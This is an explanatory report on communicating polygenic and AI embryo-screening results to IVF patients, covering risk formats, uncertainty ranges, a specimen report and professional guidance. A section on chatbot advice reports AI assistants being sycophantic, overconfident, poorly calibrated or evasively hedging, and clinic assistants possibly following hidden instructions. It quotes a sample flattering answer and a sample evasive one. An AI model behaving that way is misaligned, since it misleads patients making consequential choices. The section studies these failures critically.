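A careful estimate of a score's uncertainty does not help a patient who misreads the score, and percentiles are especially easy to misread. Driver, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool*, showed 325 students at an American university hypothetical polygenic scores for alcohol use disorder. Among the students who received no explanation, 85% understood that a score at the 75th percentile meant an above-average risk. But 77% also agreed that it meant a just over 75% chance of developing the disorder, when it meant only that the score was higher than those of 75% of people.

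Another group first read a web page about polygenic scores, and 66% of them still made the same mistake. They spent an average of less than two minutes on the page, so a longer explanation might work better. A company could avoid the problem by leaving out percentiles.

### Half the risk, or two fewer cases in 100

In one example for their calculator, Klausner and colleagues describe a couple who already have a child with type 1 diabetes and whose own scores are high. Choosing the lowest-scored of five embryos would cut the next child's risk from 4.45% to 2.24%. A company could describe this as halving the risk or as about two fewer cases per 100 children. Both are correct, but people respond to them very differently.

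*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of hypothetical medicines in which 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, and 15% did when they read the same benefit in absolute terms. In another study it cites, 94% of doctors judged a drug effective when given the relative figure, and 68% did when given the absolute one.

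Farmer and colleagues' experiment used a real BBC news story from 2019 about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported 19 cases per 100 people who ate few mushrooms and 9 per 100 who ate many. The other reported only a 50% lower risk. Of the 1,093 readers who answered questions afterwards, 189 had read the relative version and had to estimate the absolute risks. Their median error was 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Another 313 had read the absolute version and only had to recall its figures, with a median error of zero. Recalling a figure is easier than estimating one, but a patient who receives only a relative figure also has to estimate the absolute risks. Readers found the absolute version as interesting and as easy to follow as the relative one.

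Absolute risks need a baseline. For *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores* (2022), Terek, Del Rosario and colleagues interviewed 40 African American and Hispanic parents about hypothetical reports that put their child at high risk of type 2 diabetes or asthma. Half preferred absolute risks and 37% preferred relative ones. But the absolute risks were 2% for diabetes and 9.1% for asthma over ten years, with no average for comparison. Many parents thought these sounded low, and one wondered whether everybody's risk would be 2%.

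*Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, recommends natural frequencies, such as "9 out of 100 people like you", which people consistently understand better than percentages. It also recommends drawing 100 small figures and colouring in those affected, which helps even people who struggle with numbers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, adds that a risk should be stated with the time period and the group of people it applies to.

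### Words make small risks sound large

People interpret words for probability, such as "rare" and "common", very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies and found that people's average estimate for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and for "common" from 34% to 71%. In European drug leaflets, "common" means 1–10%. Some doctors use words because they worry that patients won't understand numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups surveyed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

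*Words or numbers?*, which combined results from several experiments, found that people who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number. But at most half of the people who received numbers gave the right probability afterwards.

Readers can also take the word next to a number as the whole result. In *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report*, participants often summed up their result with a category such as "average" or "increased" risk. Many didn't understand the odds ratio beside it, and one took a value of 1.1 to mean twice another person's risk. Colour had a similar effect on the parents in Terek and colleagues' study. One said that the red section "freaks me out", but that the report was less frightening when read closely.

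### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A company may fear that giving a range with a score will make customers trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to uncertainty, with 10,519 participants in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also read a range, 10% to 34%, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it, while the vague statement reduced trust in both.

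In an earlier experiment with 1,122 people, described in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) similarly found that a vague sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in a statistic by 0.75 standard deviations. A range lowered it by 0.17, a drop that chance could explain. When they halved or doubled the width of the range in a second experiment, readers still thought the number about equally uncertain. A patient may therefore notice that a risk has a range without realising that the range is too wide to separate two embryos, so the report has to tell her when it is.

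The closest experiment on embryo screening is in Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*. The researchers showed 192 American adults sample reports on two embryos. They explained that the scores were only genetic estimates, that environment and chance also mattered, and that accuracy was lower for people of non-European ancestry. Half the participants then rated 13 concerns about screening before giving their opinion of it, and the other half rated them afterwards.

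| Opinion of polygenic embryo screening | Concerns last | Concerns first |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 71% | 43% |
| Neither approve nor disapprove | 19% | 43% |
| Disapprove | 10% | 14% |

The concerns moved people mainly from approval to uncertainty. These concerns included eugenics and inequality as well as parents' false expectations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stating a score's limits. The participants were also members of the public with no embryos to choose between. But the result suggests that readers may have made up their minds before they reach a list of limitations at the end of a report.

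### How a score sways embryologists

Patients often rely on an embryologist to interpret an image score, but the score can influence the embryologist. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, tested this with 61 embryologists from 12 clinics. Several of the researchers worked for Kai Health, the Korean company that developed the software. The test had 90 questions, each showing photographs of four embryos, one of which had led to a pregnancy. The embryologists ranked the four without help, then again with the software's scores beside the photographs.

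| | Successful embryo ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Embryologists alone | 38% |
| Embryologists with AI scores | 50% |
| AI alone | 66% |

The scores also increased agreement among the embryologists, with κ rising from 0.39 to 0.52. Those with five years' experience or less followed the software more closely than their senior colleagues and improved more, from 37% to 52% compared with 40% to 50%.

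The software's 66% looks too high. Its AUC on the full test set was 0.716, and a model with that AUC should pick the one success out of four only about 49% of the time if its scores are normally distributed. On 90 questions, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The questions may have suited the software, and if so, following it would help less in a clinic.

The software's first choice was wrong on 31 questions, and the researchers don't report separately how the embryologists did on those. The embryologists' average number of correct answers rose from about 35 to 46. They could have corrected 11 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 16 and abandoned five right answers because the software disagreed. Embryologists who followed the software more closely scored higher, but that would be expected whenever the software is right more often than they are, so it doesn't show that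 they could recognise its errors.

A better test would include some deliberately wrong scores. In the meantime, clinics could have embryologists record their own choice before they see the software's, and tell the patient when the two differ. If the embryologist sees the software's choice first, the patient may mistake their agreement for two independent opinions.

### What commercial reports show

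Orchid's embryo report gives three figures for each disease. In the schizophrenia example in Orchid's published guide to the report, the embryo's lifetime risk is roughly 1 in 100, which is 1.1 times the average and puts the embryo at the 58th percentile. The first figure is clear, but readers in the studies above misunderstood figures like the other two. A customer who made the students' mistake would read the 58th percentile as a 58% risk, when the risk is about 1%.

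The guide gives no range for any of the three figures. An error of 0.16 standard deviations, the average that Herasight found for two embryos with sparse DNA data, would move an embryo from the 58th percentile to the 52nd or the 64th. Orchid sequences embryos more thoroughly, so its reading errors may be smaller, but errors in the score's weights would remain. Herasight does show customers the range of likely values around its IQ prediction.

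Orchid labels an embryo's risk as elevated only if its score is above about the 97th percentile and its risk is at least twice the average. A strict rule makes sense, because an ordinary embryo with twelve unrelated scores has a 31% chance of exceeding the 97th percentile on at least one. But embryos without the label can still differ greatly in risk.

Orchid is more careful elsewhere. On its calculator page, it explains that the lowest-risk embryo will on average be 35% below the parents' baseline risk for coronary artery disease, but that the reduction may be 20% for some families and not meaningful for others. In another guide, it warns that embryos can rank differently for different diseases, and that a score that leaves out family history can give the wrong absolute risk.

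Companies are also hard to compare because they use different conventions to report risk reductions. Astral Codex Ten had to adjust the published figures before putting them in one table.

More results can also make a report harder to use. According to Femtech Insider, the Nucleus software compares embryos on more than 900 hereditary conditions as well as on traits. Parents then have to decide how much each result matters. A reader of *The practical guide to superbabies* suggested first removing any embryo that scores worse than another on every trait the couple cares about. If the scores are unrelated, this works well for two traits, leaving 2.3 of five embryos on average, but with four traits about four of the five remain. The method also counts tiny differences as real, so it could remove an embryo whose scores can't be reliably distinguished from another's.

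### A specimen report for five embryos

The following report covers one disease, type 2 diabetes, for a couple with five embryos.

> About 20 in 100 people develop type 2 diabetes during their lives. Among children from embryos picked at random from your five, about 17 in 100 would.

| Embryo | Expected cases per 100 children with this score | Range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5–15 | Lower risk, tied with embryo 3 |
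| 3 | 8 | 5–13 | Lower risk, tied with embryo 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 12–27 | Middle, tied with embryo 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 11–26 | Middle, tied with embryo 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 21–40 | Higher risk |

> "Tied" means that the data cannot reliably show which embryo has the lower risk. If embryo 1 or 3 leads to a birth, the child's chance of avoiding diabetes is about 91 in 100, compared with 83 in 100 for an embryo picked at random. If neither leads to a birth, most or all of this benefit is lost. In 100 pairs of siblings where only one has diabetes, that sibling has the higher score in about 69 pairs, compared with the 50 you would expect to get right by guessing. These figures apply to couples of north-western European ancestry with no known family history of diabetes. Nobody knows how food, exercise and treatment will change these risks by the time your child is an adult, and children selected with this score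 have not yet been followed into middle age. The score does not predict which embryo will lead to a pregnancy, or the risk of other diseases.

The embryos are invented, and their parents have average scores. The lifetime risk of 19.9% and the R² of 0.21 are those Klausner and colleagues used for diabetes. The ranges assume that errors in the weights and in reading the DNA could shift an embryo's liability by up to 0.25 standard deviations either way, and the difference between two embryos by up to 0.30. A company would have to replace these margins with its own measurements.

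The sibling figure of 69 also comes from the liability model, on the assumption that the score keeps its full accuracy within families. A real report should give a count from actual sibling pairs. Kelly and colleagues counted only 60 in 100 for a different diabetes score.

The report gives every risk as a number per 100 children because the BBC readers guessed badly without absolute figures. It puts a baseline next to each risk because the parents misjudged absolute figures shown without one. It uses whole numbers because the ranges are too wide for a decimal place to mean anything. It doesn't use percentiles or the color red. Orchid's rule would not label any of these embryos' risks as elevated, although the highest is more than three times the lowest.

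The report should state ties in words, because readers pay little attention to the width of a range and because patients who compare ranges by eye might mistake an overlap for a tie. The ranges for embryos 1 and 2 overlap, but siblings' scores share many of the same errors, so the difference between these two is more certain than their separate ranges suggest. Within each tie, the report lists the embryos by laboratory number so that the order doesn't imply a preference.

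Embryos in a cohort won't always divide neatly into groups. Embryo A may be tied with B, and B with C, while A is clearly lower than C. The report should then compare the embryos in pairs. Ties may be common, since *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that differences between siblings' breast cancer scores were usually modest.

The chance of pregnancy should go on a separate page, with the clinic's own results. If 148 of a clinic's last 370 transfers of embryos with similar image scores led to a birth, the page could say "40 in 100, range 35 to 45". That range covers only the uncertainty in the clinic's average, so the page should add that individual embryos in the group may have better or worse chances. Combining this chance with the diabetes risk in a single score would hide any conflict between them, such as embryo 4 having the best chance of birth but not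 the lowest diabetes risk.

### Would ranges confuse anxious patients?

Van der Bles and colleagues note that doctors are often reluctant to discuss uncertainty because they fear it will overwhelm patients. In their first experiment, they found no significant effect of disclosing uncertainty on readers' mood. But those readers had seen statistics about unemployment, tigers or global temperatures, and a patient with three frozen embryos has much more at stake.

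The parents in Terek and colleagues' study are a closer comparison, although their reports were hypothetical. Those reports had no ranges, yet 40% of the parents felt anxious and 33% felt worried. The words "high risk" and the red section caused much of the alarm, and several parents felt calmer after reading further. Removing the ranges from an embryo report would therefore not make it reassuring, and would make small differences between embryos look more important than they are.

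Some patients will still find five ranges hard to take in. The report could open with one sentence, such as "Embryos 1 and 3 have the lowest estimated risk, and we cannot tell them apart", and put the table below it. A conversation would help too. 88% of the parents thought it highly valuable to have their child's doctor explain the results, and Orchid already includes a session with a genetic counsellor. None of these experiments tested ranges on patients choosing among their own embryos. A clinic could test this by randomly giving patients reports with or without ranges, then measuring their understanding, their anxiety and which embryo they choose.

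### Is it paternalistic to withhold a weak ranking?

ASRM (2025), the American professional society for reproductive medicine, concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic embryo screening at this time. A couple who have already paid for the test, though, could reasonably object if a clinic hid the results because it considered them too weak. Weak information can still be useful. If embryos 1 and 3 are equal in every other respect, the couple lose nothing by choosing embryo 3, which has the slightly lower score. Under the specimen's assumptions, there is about a 65% chance that embryo 3 actually has the lower genetic risk.

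The specimen gives the couple both estimates, 8 and 9 in 100, but does not rank one embryo above the other. A company could add the 65% for anyone who wants it. The company should also publish its cut-off for a tie, because the cut-off is a judgement. A couple who are happy to act on a 65% chance can then ignore the cut-off.

A forced order can be paternalistic too, because it makes a trade-off for the couple without telling them. Suppose embryo 1 has a 45% chance of leading to a pregnancy and embryo 3 has a 40% chance. Transferring embryo 3 first because of its diabetes score would lead to five fewer pregnancies per 100 first transfers and about one fewer case of diabetes per 100 children born. Most couples would probably refuse that trade if they saw the numbers. A couple who have watched a parent lose a leg to diabetes might accept it, but their report should use a baseline risk that accounts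 for their family history.

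## What should an AI assistant tell a patient who asks which embryo to choose?

A patient may paste a page of percentages about her embryos into a chatbot and ask which one to transfer. She might use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or one supplied by her clinic or testing company. Both kinds run on language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text. No published study appears to have tested how well these assistants advise patients on ranking embryos. The closest evidence comes from tests covering an inherited blood disease, IVF outcomes and common questions about pregnancy.

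### Tests on genetic counselling and IVF

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, tested ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast on thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose severe forms require lifelong transfusions. The models first answered 1,080 exam questions. All four got more than 90% of the single-choice and true-or-false questions right, but their accuracy on the harder multiple-choice questions ranged from 72% to 87%.

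The models then worked through the test results of 150 real couples from a hospital in southern China. Six counsellors, each with over 20 years' experience, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Task | Lowest average accuracy score | Highest (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the test results | 4.68 | 4.92 |
| Estimate the child's genetic risk | 4.34 | 4.83 |
| Predict how ill the child would be | 3.79 | 4.62 |
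| Recommend what to do | 3.72 | 4.60 |

Senior counsellors did the same cases for comparison. Three of the models came close to them at interpreting results, but all four scored lower on the other tasks. The graders also found 145 severe errors, which could mislead a clinical decision, among 600 sets of answers, so at most 24% of the sets contained one. All the severe errors involved alpha-thalassaemia, alone or combined with the beta form, where symptoms are harder to predict from genes. The graders could see which model had written each answer, which may have influenced their scores.

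A polygenic report already contains estimated risks, so explaining them is easier for an assistant than answering a patient who asks how her mother's diabetes changes them.

*Study of comparative performance of general-purpose LLM-based systems in predicting IVF outcomes* (Dinç, Öz and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini written summaries of 1,473 past IVF cycles at a Turkish university clinic and asked each model for the percentage chance of pregnancy. The actual pregnancy rate was 21.8%. The last row of the table shows the result of giving every patient that figure and always predicting "no pregnancy".

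| | AUC | Correct yes-or-no predictions | R² of the stated chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.69 | 72.4% | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 68.0% | −0.22 |
| Gemini | 0.71 | 78.3% | 0.03 |
| 21.8% for everyone | 0.50 | 78.2% | 0 |

A negative R² means the stated percentages fitted the outcomes worse than a single average would have. ChatGPT and DeepSeek could partly separate patients with good prospects from those with poor ones, but their percentages were inaccurate. Gemini predicted just one more patient's outcome correctly than always predicting failure would have. The models had no information about this clinic's success rate, so recalibration might fix some of the error. But ChatGPT's forecasts of usable embryos were also off by 3.6 on average, when patients had an average of only 1.3. It must mostly have guessed too high, so a patient who asked it how many embryos to expect would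 probably have been disappointed.

An assistant can also answer the same question differently when asked again. In *Accuracy and Readability of GPT‐4o Responses to Top Pregnancy FAQs*, Arora, Zayat and Doulaveris (2026) asked GPT-4o, an old model, 50 common pregnancy questions twice, and the two answers differed materially for 37 of them. The four models that Zhong and colleagues tested gave the same answer in all five rounds to about 93–95% of single-choice questions, but only to 72–84% of multiple-choice ones. Most of these models have since been released in newer versions, which may make fewer errors.

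### Why stated confidence can mislead

Developers train a language model on text, then have people rate or compare its answers and train it to produce more of the kinds they prefer. A rater can tell whether an answer about embryos is clear and kind, but not whether embryo 3 would have become the more intelligent child. If raters like confident answers, training rewards confidence even when the evidence doesn't justify it.

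Scoring the model against real outcomes would have a different effect. As calculated earlier, the higher-scored of two siblings has the higher IQ about 62% of the time. Suppose an assistant gives this a probability q, and its penalty is the squared distance between q and the outcome (1 if the higher-scored sibling does have the higher IQ, 0 if not):

expected penalty = 0.62 × (1 − q)² + 0.38 × q²

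The penalty is smallest, about 0.24, when the stated confidence q is 0.62, and rises to about 0.34 when q is 0.95. But if people approve more of an answer the surer it sounds, approval is highest when q is 1.

Relying on users' approval has caused problems in practice. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. In its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

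Researchers test whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy by asking it to state its confidence in each answer. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Gemini read heart traces and gave an average confidence of 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, so a doctor could have learned almost nothing from its confidence about whether a reading was correct. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant link between ChatGPT-5's confidence and its accuracy.

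The most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy on medical questions but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came third for accuracy and first for calibration. Larger models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series were better calibrated than smaller ones, so calibration may improve as models do.

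Models can also be too cautious, and if an assistant hedges everything, a patient can't tell which warnings matter. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 on diseases that blister the mouth. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 25 percentage points for Claude and 8 for Gemini. Yet Claude's probabilities were slightly better by squared error, the measure used in the formula above. That would be very hard to achieve if Claude's confidence were 25 points too high, so it was probably underconfident.

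The questions in all these tests had known answers, but an embryo's future IQ is unknown. An assistant can be 99% sure that embryo 3 has the higher polygenic score for IQ and should still put the chance that it would have the higher IQ at only about 60%. An assistant that says only that it is "confident" conflates these two probabilities.

### Marketing and old facts

Assistants that search the web can pass on sellers' claims. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, 23.4% of which led to businesses selling treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

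The count doesn't measure how many answers were wrong, and stem-cell clinics differ from embryo-testing companies. But patients in both markets are hopeful and often desperate, and sellers have good reason to publish many web pages. Some of the linked businesses were autism therapy clinics that didn't offer stem cells, and the researchers think the clinics had written about stem cells to attract search traffic.

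A search for embryo tests might bring up Nucleus's pitch, "Have your best baby", which Komando quotes. Respectable sources can mislead too. Scientific American cites a 2023 review in which AI predicted successful pregnancies with 81.5% accuracy and embryologists with 51%, but the software led by only about 2.5 points in the paired-photograph test described earlier. An assistant that repeated the magazine's numbers would greatly exaggerate the software's advantage.

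A model's training text also stops at some date, so an assistant that relied on older pages might repeat the 2019 estimate of the IQ gain. A newer score gives roughly twice that gain under the same ideal assumptions. Searching the web can correct this, but it also exposes the assistant to marketing again.

### Agreeing with what the patient hopes

Patients often reveal which answer they want. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude gave in to this kind of pressure. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27%. A second Claude model classified each answer as sycophantic or not, meaning whether it agreed or praised too readily.

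One study found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't. A patient who replies "but embryo 3 feels right to us" is pushing back.

Newer models were less sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added training examples aimed at the problem but couldn't say how much they helped, because so much else changes between models. An automatic grader can also misjudge conversations, particularly when it comes from the same family as the model it is grading.

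A patient can run a rough test of whether an assistant is just agreeing with her. She can open two new conversations, paste the same report into both, and say in one that she is leaning towards embryo 3 and in the other that she is leaning towards embryo 5. If the assistant recommends the embryo she favoured each time, its recommendation gives her no reason to choose either one.

### What developers' rules ask for

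OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values that include honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new version, models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of and strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that they should also not tell people what they seem to want to hear.

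In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the spec that allows a model to point out consequences the user has overlooked, but not to act as though the user had already made a choice that the model merely expects. An assistant could therefore remind a patient of the diabetes in her family, but it shouldn't decide for her that health matters more than intelligence. Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

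OpenAI (2025) was more specific about medicine in the version it published a year earlier. It wanted the assistant to give information with a short disclaimer, but not the kind of definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. If a user reports feeling dizzy on standing up, a good answer explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor instead of simply announcing a diagnosis. OpenAI also treated using the disclaimer to avoid answering as a violation. For example, it rejected a reply that only disclaims expertise and lists some general considerations when a user asks whether to buy a particular share.

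Anthropic wants Claude to be frank and to acknowledge its limits, and says Claude isn't designed to provide medical guidance. ThePrint reports that Claude acknowledged its limitations in only 47% of guidance conversations, though this may not have been necessary in some of them.

### When the clinic supplies the assistant

The developer of a general assistant earns nothing extra if a patient buys a polygenic test, though it benefits if she likes the answers and comes back. A testing company or clinic earns money from the test, the upgrade and perhaps another cycle. In Britain, around three-quarters of IVF cycles in 2023 were privately funded, according to King's Global Affairs, and some clinics charge for AI embryo selection. These clinics have a financial interest in how their assistants answer a patient who asks whether the AI ranking is worth paying for.

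A supplied assistant has one advantage over a general one, because the company can connect it to the patient's file, including her ancestry, the reference group and the accuracy of the score. It could then explain figures that a general assistant would have to ask about.

The company also writes the assistant's instructions, which the patient can't see. It could tell the assistant to quote only relative risks, or to avoid discussing sibling tests. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an assistant should not quietly follow hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user. In one example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The assistant should say that it can't use miles before giving the distance in kilometres. By the same logic, an assistant restricted to relative risks should say that it can't give absolute ones. But instructions that the developer explicitly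 marks as confidential are exempt. Even then, the assistant should refuse to answer rather than lie, but the patient might never learn what it left out.

Some supplied assistants don't have this conflict. *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* describes a GPT-4 chatbot, developed using patients' common questions and counsellors' scripts, for a South Carolina programme that offers free genetic screening to 100,000 people. Because the screening is free, the programme has less reason to exaggerate its value.

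### One report, three answers

Suppose a couple's report gives these figures for two embryos:

| | Predicted IQ | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo 3 | +6 points | 1.2 times average |
| Embryo 5 | +2 points | 0.7 times average |

The patient pastes it into an assistant, asks which embryo to choose, and adds that embryo 3 "feels like the one". An overconfident answer might be:

> Embryo 3 is the best choice. Your child will have a head start at school, and a healthy lifestyle can prevent diabetes. It sounds as if you already knew!

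This answer turns a modest difference in averages into a promise about a child. It also decides for the patient that intelligence matters more, and it congratulates her on a feeling that contains no information about the embryo. An evasive answer might be:

> Choosing an embryo is a personal decision that depends on many factors. I can't advise you because I'm not a doctor, but your fertility specialist can discuss your results with you.

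Nothing in it is false, but the patient understands her report no better than before. A calibrated answer takes more work:

> Does the report say whether "average" means the general population or people with your family history? If it means the general population, where about 20 in 100 people get type 2 diabetes, the risk would be about 24 in 100 for embryo 3 and 14 in 100 for embryo 5. Embryo 3's predicted IQ is 4 points higher, but siblings differ by much more than that for other reasons. If both embryos became children, the one from embryo 3 would have the higher IQ in roughly 61 of 100 such pairs. All these figures assume that the scores work for siblings and for people of your ancestry, which I can't check from this report. I also can't tell which embryo is more likely to lead to a birth, or how well doctors will treat diabetes in 50 years. Your clinic can tell you whether the embryos'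 grades or chromosome results differ. If they don't, the choice depends on whether the difference in diabetes risk or in predicted IQ matters more to you. You are choosing which embryo to transfer first, so you may still be able to use the other one later.

The opening question matters because the multiples can't be converted into absolute risks without a baseline. If the company's average were 30 in 100 because it had allowed for a parent with diabetes, the same multiples would give 36 and 21 in 100, a difference of 15 instead of 10. The IQ gap is 4 points whatever the baseline, as long as the report uses the same baseline for both embryos. The 61 comes from the sibling calculation used earlier, with an R² of 0.16. An assistant that doesn't have the R² for the company's score should say that 0.16 is an assumption.

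Even this answer isn't perfectly neutral. It mentions diabetes first, and "10 in 100" may look bigger than "4 points" although the two have no common scale. If the patient still asks for a recommendation, the assistant can ask what she cares about most and tell her which embryo fits that priority. For a couple who mainly want to avoid diabetes, the figures favour embryo 5, and refusing to confirm that would be unhelpful.

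### Refer the patient or give her the numbers?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that language models should not be used on their own for risk assessment or final counselling decisions. Dinç and colleagues advise against using general models to support IVF decisions until researchers have tested them prospectively at several centres. Both sets of results support referring patients to a clinician, who can also see the embryo grades, chromosome results and family history, and is accountable for the advice. A fluent answer with a wrong calculation looks like a correct one, and the patient may well act on it. Anthropic cites a UK AI Security Institute study which found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance even when the stakes are high.

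The first reason to give the patient the numbers is that she already has them. If the assistant sends her away, she may go on misreading a percentile as a risk, as most of the students in the earlier experiment did. She may also have nobody else to ask. Japan had only 389 certified genetic counsellors at the end of 2023, according to *Evaluating and Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models for Genetic Counseling Support*, and Anthropic found users who had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A clinician isn't always a neutral alternative, because the clinic may profit from the test and relative risks sway doctors as well as patients.

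Each side is right about a different task. In the thalassaemia study, most of the models were about as good as senior counsellors at interpreting a report but worse than them at estimating risks. An assistant should therefore explain the figures in the patient's report, including that 0.7 times 20 in 100 is 14 in 100. If she asks how much her mother's diabetes should change the result, the assistant should refer her to a genetic counsellor and help her write down the question: "What is the absolute risk for each embryo once you include our family history?"

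## What do medical bodies and regulators ask of these tests?

An AI assistant can explain a report correctly and still mislead a patient if the company's figures are wrong. Patients can rarely check those figures, so they depend on professional societies, which advise doctors, and on regulators, which can keep a product off the market. The societies have advised doctors not to offer polygenic screening and to be cautious with AI embryo grading. Regulators in the United States and Europe review at least some image software before clinics can buy it, but no American federal agency has to check a polygenic score.

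### What the professional bodies say

In 2022 the European Society of Human Genetics called polygenic embryo screening "an unproven, unethical practice", and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology supported that position. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published a statement in February 2024. Its president, Susan Klugman, said the test was "not recommended for clinical use" while research and guidelines were needed, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. ACMG contrasted the sellers' slogan, "choice over chance", with the few published studies that supported the test. ACMG also says in its general guidance on polygenic scores, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*, that embryo scoring "should not be offered at this time".

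The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) represents the doctors who would order the test. On 8 December 2025, it announced its conclusion that the test "should not be offered as a clinical service at this time" and should be used only in research supervised by an ethics board (ASRM, 2025). ASRM also rejects any selection for traits such as height and intelligence as outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The full opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), gives its reasons.

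Several of ASRM's reasons appeared in earlier sections, including weak data on people of non-European ancestry, small embryo cohorts and the unknown conditions in which today's embryos would grow old. Others concern families. Couples may go through extra IVF cycles to find a lower-risk embryo. If they transfer embryos in order of risk, they may see their younger children as less healthy. A child who knows she had a low score may take less care of herself. ASRM presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how common they would be.

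ASRM uses type 1 diabetes to show how relative risks can mislead. Screening might lower the risk by 35%, but only 0.34% of Americans have the disease, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, or one case avoided for about every 830 children. This warning is fair for most couples, but the couple with an affected child in an earlier example stood to gain 2.2 percentage points, about 18 times as much. ASRM acknowledges that family history raises the absolute risk but makes no separate recommendation for such couples. It also estimates that polygenic scores account for only 5–10% of the variation in disease. That is too low for some diseases; the type 2 diabetes score in the earlier examples explains 21% of the variance in liability.

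ASRM is more lenient about AI. In *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), it advises clinics to "proceed with caution". It finds that the advantages of AI grading so far are "purely to benefit workflow in the laboratory", and it wants more prospective studies, including randomised trials, before widespread adoption. It also warns that some clinics advertise unproven benefits to gain a commercial advantage.

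ASRM's advice is sound, but it describes the evidence less carefully. Its opinion says the iDAScore trial "showed no harm" from AI selection, although the trial could not rule out nearly eight fewer pregnancies per 100 first transfers. It also says an early time-lapse model had "high predictive power" because of its AUC of 0.93, which was calculated by counting discarded embryos as failures.

ASRM has good reason to be stricter about polygenic screening, because the screening may lead fertile couples to undergo IVF and most of its predictions can't be checked for decades.

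### What would count as proof?

ASRM wants clinical use to wait until researchers have settled concerns about safety and efficacy. It also notes that nobody can properly assess long-term predictions until the children reach the relevant ages. Waiting that long could keep a heart disease score out of clinics until the 2070s, by which time it would be long obsolete.

Defenders call this an impossible standard and argue that sibling comparisons, as a natural version of a randomised trial, have already provided the proof.

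A conventional trial would face other obstacles besides a long wait. Suppose researchers randomly assigned couples to choose an embryo with or without a score and wanted an 80% chance of detecting the predicted benefit. The table uses ASRM's figures for type 1 diabetes in the general population and the earlier examples for the other two rows.

| Disease and couples | Risk without and with the score | Children needed | When cases appear |
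|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, general population | 0.34% and 0.22% | About 62,000 | Often in childhood |
| Type 1 diabetes, affected sibling and high-scoring parents | 4.45% and 2.24% | About 2,100 | Often in childhood |
| Type 2 diabetes, general population | 19.9% and 14.2% | About 1,400 | Mostly in middle age or later |

The first trial would be far too large for an industry that has so far served hundreds of prospective parents. The second would be difficult but conceivable for a large group of clinics, and it would study the families with the most to gain. The third would need few children but a very long follow-up.

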